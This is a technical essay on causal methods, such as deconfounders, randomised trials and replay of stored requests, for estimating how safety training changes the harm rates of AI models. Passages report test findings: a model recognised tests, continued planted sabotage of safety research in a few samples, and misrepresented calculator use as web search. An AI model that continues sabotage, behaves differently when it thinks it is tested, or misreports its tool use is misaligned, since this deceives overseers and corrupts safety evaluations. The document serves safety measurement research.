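Safety benchmarks contain harmful requests made during tests, while most user traffic consists of harmless requests made in ordinary use. In both cases, a model would behave the same way whether it was responding to harmfulness or to being tested. A "harmful request" feature and a "being tested" feature would rise and fall together in such data, so an autoencoder might merge them into one. Only harmful requests in ordinary use distinguish the two explanations.

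The UK AI Security Institute tried to create realistic cases when it tested Claude Opus 5 for sabotage of safety research. In the excerpt in Anthropic's system card, the institute reports that the model said unprompted that it might be in a test in only 9.8% of runs. But when the testers showed it a real deployment record beside a synthetic copy and asked which was which, it chose correctly 95% of the time. In another test, the model had to continue work that already contained sabotage, and it actively continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 samples. The institute considers it unclear how far models can act on an awareness of being tested that they don't write down, so it does not treat these good results as a reliable guide to behaviour in deployment.

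## Logs in which users choose the model: factor models, randomised trials and replay

Harmful requests from ordinary use would separate those two explanations, and developers' production logs already contain them. But many services let users choose which model answers, and the factors that influence that choice can also affect the outcome. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, give the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it and then rates its summaries more highly. In programming, a difficult codebase can affect both which assistant a developer chooses and whether the resulting code works. Someone who plans to misuse an answer may pick a checkpoint that rarely refuses, and is also more likely than other users to act on the answer.

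An analyst can try to infer such traits from the pattern of choices, as the deconfounder does, or can add data in which users didn't choose the model.

### Tastes inferred from viewing records

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *The Deconfounded Recommender*, applied the deconfounder to film recommendations. A recommender needs to know how a user would rate a film if she watched it, but users rate only the films they chose to watch, and they choose films they expect to like. Each film is a separate cause, so there are thousands of causes. The method has four steps:

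1. Fit a factor model (Poisson factorisation) to the record of who watched what, ignoring the ratings.
2. For each user u and film i, compute âᵤᵢ, the model's expectation of whether u watched i. This is the substitute confounder.
3. Fit the ratings with the equation yᵤᵢ(a) = (θᵤ · βᵢ)a + γᵤâᵤᵢ + noise, where a is 1 if the user watched the film, θᵤ describes the user's preferences and βᵢ the film's attributes.
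4. Predict yᵤᵢ(1) for every film the user hasn't watched, and recommend the highest.

Wang and colleagues describe an American who mostly watches westerns but gave high ratings to two Korean dramas, which are hard to find where she lives. An ordinary recommender gives those two ratings little weight, but the deconfounded recommender gives them more because she was unlikely to come across the dramas.

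They tested the method on two datasets that include ratings of randomly chosen items. In one, 5,400 Yahoo users each rated ten random songs, and in the other, 290 shoppers each rated 16 random coats. The table gives the mean squared error on these random items for three kinds of ratings model. The weighted versions use inverse propensity weighting, which gives more weight to ratings of items the user was unlikely to choose.

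| Ratings model | Songs: unadjusted | Songs: weighted | Songs: deconfounded | Coats: unadjusted | Coats: weighted | Coats: deconfounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | 1.963 | 1.893 | 1.768 | 1.422 | 1.358 | 1.341 |
| Poisson | 1.539 | 1.513 | 1.447 | 1.657 | 1.631 | 1.657 |
| Weighted factorisation | 2.047 | 1.845 | 1.658 | 1.658 | 1.612 | 1.569 |

The deconfounded version had the lowest error in five of the six comparisons. It didn't always help with users new to the system. For the probabilistic model on coats, its error for these users was 1.540, compared with 1.490 without adjustment. The choice of ratings model mattered at least as much as the adjustment, since the unadjusted Poisson model beat two of the three deconfounded models on songs.

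This is better evidence than the film-revenue study, because random items show how people rate things they didn't choose. The theory still has the usual weaknesses, since it assumes no single-item confounders and infinitely many items, and relies on the disputed Theorem 7. But the bias from omitting the other causes matters less here, because watching one film probably has little effect on a user's rating of another.

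### When model choices resemble film choices

A log of model choices has the same structure if a service offers dozens of models and most users try several of them. The causes are whether a user has tried each model, and the outcomes are the user's ratings or harm rates with each one. People who look for permissive models would tend to try many such models, and a factor model could detect the resulting correlation. A log with only two checkpoints has too few causes for this.

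Even with dozens of models, the method would miss an important confounder, the riskiness of each request. A film fan's tastes are fairly stable, but the riskiness of a user's requests varies. Suppose a user sends homework questions to the safety-trained checkpoint and dangerous questions to the old one. The latent variable describes the user, so it is the same for both kinds of request, and adjusting for it does not remove the confounding.

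Making each request a separate unit doesn't solve this. Exactly one model answers each request, so the indicators for the models always add up to 1. Independent variables can have a constant sum only if each is constant. A latent variable that makes the indicators independent must therefore determine which model answers, so overlap fails.

### A log, a trial and a replay

Jin and Syrgkanis rely on extra data instead of a factor model. Their causal graph has five variables: the context X (the request and everything else the model receives), the user's hidden traits U, the chosen model A, its output M and the outcome Y. The hidden traits affect both the choice of model and the outcome. The graph assumes that U doesn't affect M once X and A are fixed, because the model responds only to its input. It also assumes that A affects Y only through M, which would be false if users rated an output higher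 because it came from a famous model.

The design combines three sources of data:

- A large log records contexts, models, outputs and outcomes, but users chose the models.
- A small randomised trial records the same variables, with chance choosing the model.
- A replay runs any model on stored contexts and produces outputs, but no outcomes.

The aim is to find q(x, a), the average outcome if model a answered context x, and μ(a), the average of q over all contexts. The difference in μ between two checkpoints is the effect of replacing one with the other. Jin and Syrgkanis make five assumptions, numbered A1 to A5 (not to be confused with the causes A1 to Am):

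- **A1.** The trial chooses the model at random.
- **A2.** Replayed outputs have the same distribution as the outputs the model would produce in service, and the trial could have produced them too.
- **A3.** The outcome depends on the context, output and user in the same way in the log, in the trial and after an intervention.
- **A4.** Given the context and the model, the user's hidden traits are independent of the output. This restricts the method to single answers from a model with no memory of the user beyond X.
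- **A5.** The trial's contexts come from the population of interest.

Their scoring rule is the average outcome in the trial for a given context and output:

r*(x, m) = E[Y | X = x, M = m, trial]

The identification theorem is that

q(x, a) = average of r*(x, M) over the outputs M that replay produces for x and a

and that averaging q over contexts gives μ. The proof has four steps:

1. By A1, the model is independent of the user's traits in the trial, and by A4 the output adds no dependence on them. The traits are therefore independent of the model and output together, given the context, so r* is free of self-selection.
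2. By A3, the same scoring rule applies if the developer puts model a into service.
3. By A2, replay gives the distribution of outputs under that intervention. Averaging r* over it gives q(x, a).
4. By A5, averaging q over the trial's contexts gives μ(a).

None of the steps uses the log. Jin and Syrgkanis conclude that the log is unnecessary for identification and can only reduce estimation error afterwards. However large the log is, the scoring rule has to be identified from the trial.

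For example, suppose that 20% of the users who send a certain kind of request are malicious. If the model gives them detailed instructions, half of them misuse the information. If it refuses, 10% find the information elsewhere and misuse it. The other users never misuse the information. In the log, 80% of the malicious users and 30% of the others choose the old checkpoint.

| | Old checkpoint | Trained checkpoint |
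|---|---|---|
| Answers with detailed instructions | 60% | 20% |
| Malicious share of its users in the log | 40% | 6.7% |
| Misuse in the log | 13.6% | 1.2% |
| Misuse if it answered everyone | 6.8% | 3.6% |

Estimated from the log, safety training cuts misuse by 12.4 percentage points, but the true effect is 3.2. In the trial, 20% of each checkpoint's users are malicious, so misuse follows 10% of detailed answers and 2% of refusals. Replay shows how often each checkpoint gives each kind of answer. The old checkpoint gives detailed answers 60% of the time and refuses 40% of the time, so its misuse rate is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2% = 6.8%. The same calculation gives 3.6% for the trained checkpoint, a difference of 3.2 points. An analyst who instead took the misuse rates for each kind of answer from the log would find 14.4% for detailed answers and 1.5% for refusals, and would estimate an effect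 of 5.2 points.

### How much each source is needed

For models in the trial, randomisation is enough to identify μ(a), because each model's average outcome in the trial equals μ(a). Jin and Syrgkanis write that identification requires both the trial and the replay, but for these models replay only makes the estimate more precise. In the example, with 1,000 requests in the trial, a direct comparison of the two checkpoints has a standard error of 1.4 points. Combining the trial's scoring rule with replay lowers it to 0.6 points. A direct comparison would need nearly five times as many requests to match that.

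The same proof extends to a checkpoint outside the trial, provided that the trial includes the checkpoint's kinds of answers. Before releasing a new checkpoint that gave detailed instructions 5% of the time, the developer could calculate that it would lead to misuse in 2.4% of cases.

They also write that identification is impossible without randomisation, but their own graph allows an exception called front-door adjustment. This method uses a recorded mediator that carries the whole effect of the cause. Here the mediator is the model's output, and the scoring rule can come from the log:

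r*(x, m) = Σₐ P(a | x) × E[Y | x, a, m, log]

In the example, misuse follows 20% of the old checkpoint's detailed answers and 3.3% of the trained checkpoint's. Since 40% of users choose the old checkpoint, the formula gives 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 3.3% = 10%, the same as the trial. The 2021 paper *Deconfounded Causal Collaborative Filtering* applies the idea to recommenders and reports better recommendations than earlier deconfounded methods on three datasets.

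The formula works only if every checkpoint in use can give every kind of answer. Two models almost never write the same long text, so an analyst must sort the answers into a few types and assume that nothing else about them matters. The effects ruled out by the two missing arrows must also be exactly zero. A randomised trial can measure the average effect without any of these assumptions, so it is still the safer choice.

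### Six ways to use the log

The log may still help, because a trial with 20 or 200 requests gives a noisy scoring rule. Jin and Syrgkanis compare six estimators of that rule, mainly by regret, which is how much worse the recommended model scores than the best one for each context. The table gives results from their summarisation test, where scores run from 0 to 1. Excess regret is the average increase in regret over the best method in each setting. The last column gives the typical error in a model's average score, with 20,000 logged cases and 100 to 800 trial cases.

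| Estimator | Use of the log | Use of the trial | Excess regret | Error in average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVCI (cross-validated causal inference) | Pools it with the trial | Sets the log's weight | 4.8% | 0.048 |
| OBS-Only | Fits the rule | None | 7.9% | 0.048 |
| Grounded | Gives a first estimate | Corrects it | 7.9% | Not reported |
| EXP-Only | None | Fits the rule | 8.8% | 0.084 |
| CVCI-Residual | Gives a first estimate and helps correct it | Sets the log's weight in the correction | 24.0% | Not reported |
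| Representation-EXP | Learns a compact description of the outputs | Fits the rule to that description | 77.6% | 0.020 |

Representation-EXP was the worst at choosing a model for each article but the best of the four at estimating each model's average score. A developer measuring the effect of safety training wants the average, so choosing an estimator by its regret could lead them to the wrong one.

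The summarisation test used 48 news articles and 20 summarisation systems, with a language model as judge. CVCI did best overall, but the differences were small. EXP-Only never uses the log, yet with 20 trial cases its regret was 0.0170 in the runs with a small log and 0.0140 in those with a large one. That difference is noise, and noise of about that size could explain many of the gaps between methods. Jin and Syrgkanis also replaced the smooth score with a steep, almost pass-or-fail one, and harm often has a threshold like that. With the steep score, EXP-Only had a lower regret than CVCI (0.038 against 0.042).

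In a semi-synthetic test, they scored summaries with a known formula, which let them vary the strength of the confounding. CVCI had the lowest regret in 12 of the 24 settings, EXP-Only in five and OBS-Only in four, never by more than 0.0021. OBS-Only won only when confounding was strong, which is odd because it is the one method that doesn't correct for confounding. The simulated confounding probably did little to change which model looked best.

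The coding test used stored patches for real software bugs. Representation-EXP was among the best methods when the score depended mostly on a patch's size and focus. Once the weight on fixing the bug rose above about 0.25, methods based on the log did better. A compact description learned from logged answers could fail in the same way for safety if it captured an answer's tone and length but not whether its instructions would work.

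In both tests with real outputs, the researchers created the "log" and the "trial" by resampling one pool of stored answers. The results therefore compare estimators under known conditions and don't test whether the assumptions hold in a real service. Jin and Syrgkanis recommend confirming any deployment decision with a live randomised trial.

### Replaying requests through two checkpoints

A developer can apply the design to safety training by running stored requests through the checkpoints from just before and just after it. Write mᵢ⁰ and mᵢ¹ for their answers to request i. The estimated effect is

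(1/n) Σ { r(xᵢ, mᵢ¹) − r(xᵢ, mᵢ⁰) }

Both checkpoints answer every request, so neither a router nor the users' own choices can confound the comparison. In the earlier example with a router, replay would recover the correct effect even if no one had recorded riskiness.

The right scoring rule r depends on the outcome. If the outcome is whether the text gives harmful help, a reliable grader can supply r without a trial, because that outcome depends only on the request and the answer. The grader shouldn't know which checkpoint wrote the answer or rely on written reasoning that training may have changed. If the outcome is whether the user acted on the answer, the developer needs a trial like the one in the misuse example. But a company is unlikely to let the public use a checkpoint that has had no safety training, so the trial would contain few of that checkpoint's most harmful answers. A2 would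 then fail, and nobody could score those answers from the trial data.

Replay can also separate the effects of changes that shipped on the same date, which is impossible from the log alone. The developer can run each checkpoint with both the old and the new standing instructions, then compare the checkpoints under the same instructions.

Replay estimates how replacing one saved checkpoint with another changes the next answer, averaged over the stored requests. It doesn't show what the training procedure would do in another run or how users would respond to the new answers, including whether they would take their risky requests elsewhere. Stored conversations also contain earlier replies from whichever model was in service. If that model had already begun to help with something dangerous, the trained checkpoint starts from a point it might rarely have reached by itself. Using only opening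 messages avoids this problem but misses harm that develops later in a conversation.

### OpenAI's replay of ChatGPT traffic

OpenAI has used replay to forecast how often new models would misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. They sampled user messages at random, kept each conversation up to that message and had the candidate model write the next reply. An automated grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same grader checked real traffic.

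Replay correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of the 13 kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by at least half. Predictions from OpenAI's usual test prompts, which come from conversations where earlier models misbehaved, were right for seven. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay at its previous level was more accurate than replay in nine of the 20 categories, and replay was no better on average.

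The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", where a model uses its browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had searched the web. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and on those of its predecessor, GPT-5.2. Switching between the two sets of conversations changed the rate by a factor of at most about 2.5. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay system and the real service.

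These tests measure how accurately replay forecasts production rates, which is not quite the same as how accurately it estimates causal effects. When GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5.1, the rate of disallowed sexual content rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies, but replay had predicted a fall from 56 to 38. Replay may have misjudged the models, or the models may have improved while the requests and system instructions changed. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, so a before-and-after comparison in production can't show whether replay estimated the causal effect correctly. The tests also compared whole releases, which differ in much more than safety training.

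Replay helps when models can recognise conventional tests. A detector classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from those tests as evaluations, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was close to that for real ones. Replay can therefore include harmful requests that look like ordinary use. However, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of one million.

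Outside researchers can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 2.4 when it used WildChat, compared with 1.75 when it used recent ChatGPT traffic. Researchers could also run WildChat through Olmo 3's published checkpoints, which would measure the effect of a training stage more directly than comparing releases.

### Why long runs break the design

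Assumption A4 fails once later inputs depend on earlier outputs. Suppose safety training lowers the chance of harmful help with a risky request from 20% to 10%. Half the users give up after a refusal, while the others reword the request and try up to twice more, with the same chance of getting harmful help each time. The old checkpoint then gives harmful help in 34% of conversations and the trained one in 19%. The effect on whole conversations is about 16 points, but replaying the opening requests gives an estimate of 10 points.

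If M is the whole conversation, it depends on the user's persistence, a hidden trait, even when the opening request and the checkpoint are fixed. The analyst could instead treat each reply as a separate output and include the conversation history in X. A4 might then hold for each reply, but the history is a mediator, so holding it fixed removes the part of the effect that comes from changing the course of the conversation.

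The problem is worse for agents, which carry out tasks through a series of tool calls. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes a mock replay, in which a new model receives the recorded tool results, from a live replay, which repeats the original plan on current systems. The recorded results are correct only while the new model makes the same calls as the old one. If each call has a 1% chance of differing from the record, the new model has a 13% chance of matching it for 200 calls. A live replay gives real responses, but the systems may have changed since the original run, and an unsafe model could do real damage.

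Williams and colleagues tried a third approach, in which another language model simulates the tool results. They tested it on about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI staff. The simulator had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only network services. A judge was shown a real and a simulated continuation and asked to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of these aids. This suggests that the simulations look realistic, but a realistic tool result can still be wrong about what a command would have done.

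Commercial systems face the same limit. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes simulated tests of customer-service agents in which any tool that changes stored data returns an invented response. The tests caught failed tool calls before customers encountered them, but did not test lasting changes or side effects, which are often what make an agent's unauthorised actions harmful.

### The time series deconfounder

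An analyst who can't replay long runs might look for a factor model that works over time. Bica, Alaa and van der Schaar (2019), in *Time Series Deconfounder*, built one for medical records, where doctors adjust several treatments as a patient's condition changes. At each step t, a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, computes a substitute confounder from the history so far:

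zₜ = g(earlier treatments, earlier covariates, earlier z)

As in the original method, the treatments at that step must be independent of one another given the substitute, but here the analyst also conditions on the current covariates. The analyst runs a predictive check at every step, then adds the substitutes to an ordinary model of outcomes over time.

The method needs most of the deconfounder's conditions to hold at every step: several treatments, no hidden single-cause confounder, a correct factor model and overlap. Because zₜ doesn't depend on the current treatments, they can still vary when zₜ is fixed, which avoids the conflict between pinpointing and overlap.

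This creates another difficulty because, apart from random noise in the network, zₜ is a function of the recorded history and contains no information that the history lacks. If adjusting for the history and zₜ removes all confounding, then so does adjusting for the history alone, which is the standard assumption that Bica and colleagues set out to weaken. Their network may summarise a long history well, but it can't recover a confounder that left no trace in that history.

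They tested the method on 5,000 simulated patients with three treatments. Its errors were close to those of a model given the hidden confounder. When they removed a recorded variable that affected only one treatment, the errors were about as large as with no correction for hidden confounding. In records of 6,256 intensive-care patients, the substitute confounders lowered prediction error by 3% to 33%. The true effects are unknown in these records, so the gain could come from a better summary of each patient's history rather than from correcting for hidden confounding.

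Bica and colleagues answer D'Amour's criticism by arguing that if an effect isn't identifiable, its estimates will have high variance. High variance isn't a reliable sign of the problem, because even a weak penalty can produce a single precise estimate, as it did in the earlier linear example.

The method is even less suited to logs of safety training than to medical records. An agent usually runs on the same checkpoint from start to finish, so the treatment of interest doesn't vary over time, and only settings such as tool permissions do. The factor model still can't detect a trait that affects only the choice of checkpoint.

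Randomising the checkpoint at the start of each run and comparing whole runs avoids these assumptions. Everything that users and tools do in response then counts as part of the effect. In the example with persistent users, 1,000 conversations per checkpoint would give an estimate of 16 points, with a margin of error of about 4. Studying rare harms takes far larger trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10 to 5 cases per 100,000 runs, a developer would need about 470,000 runs with each checkpoint.
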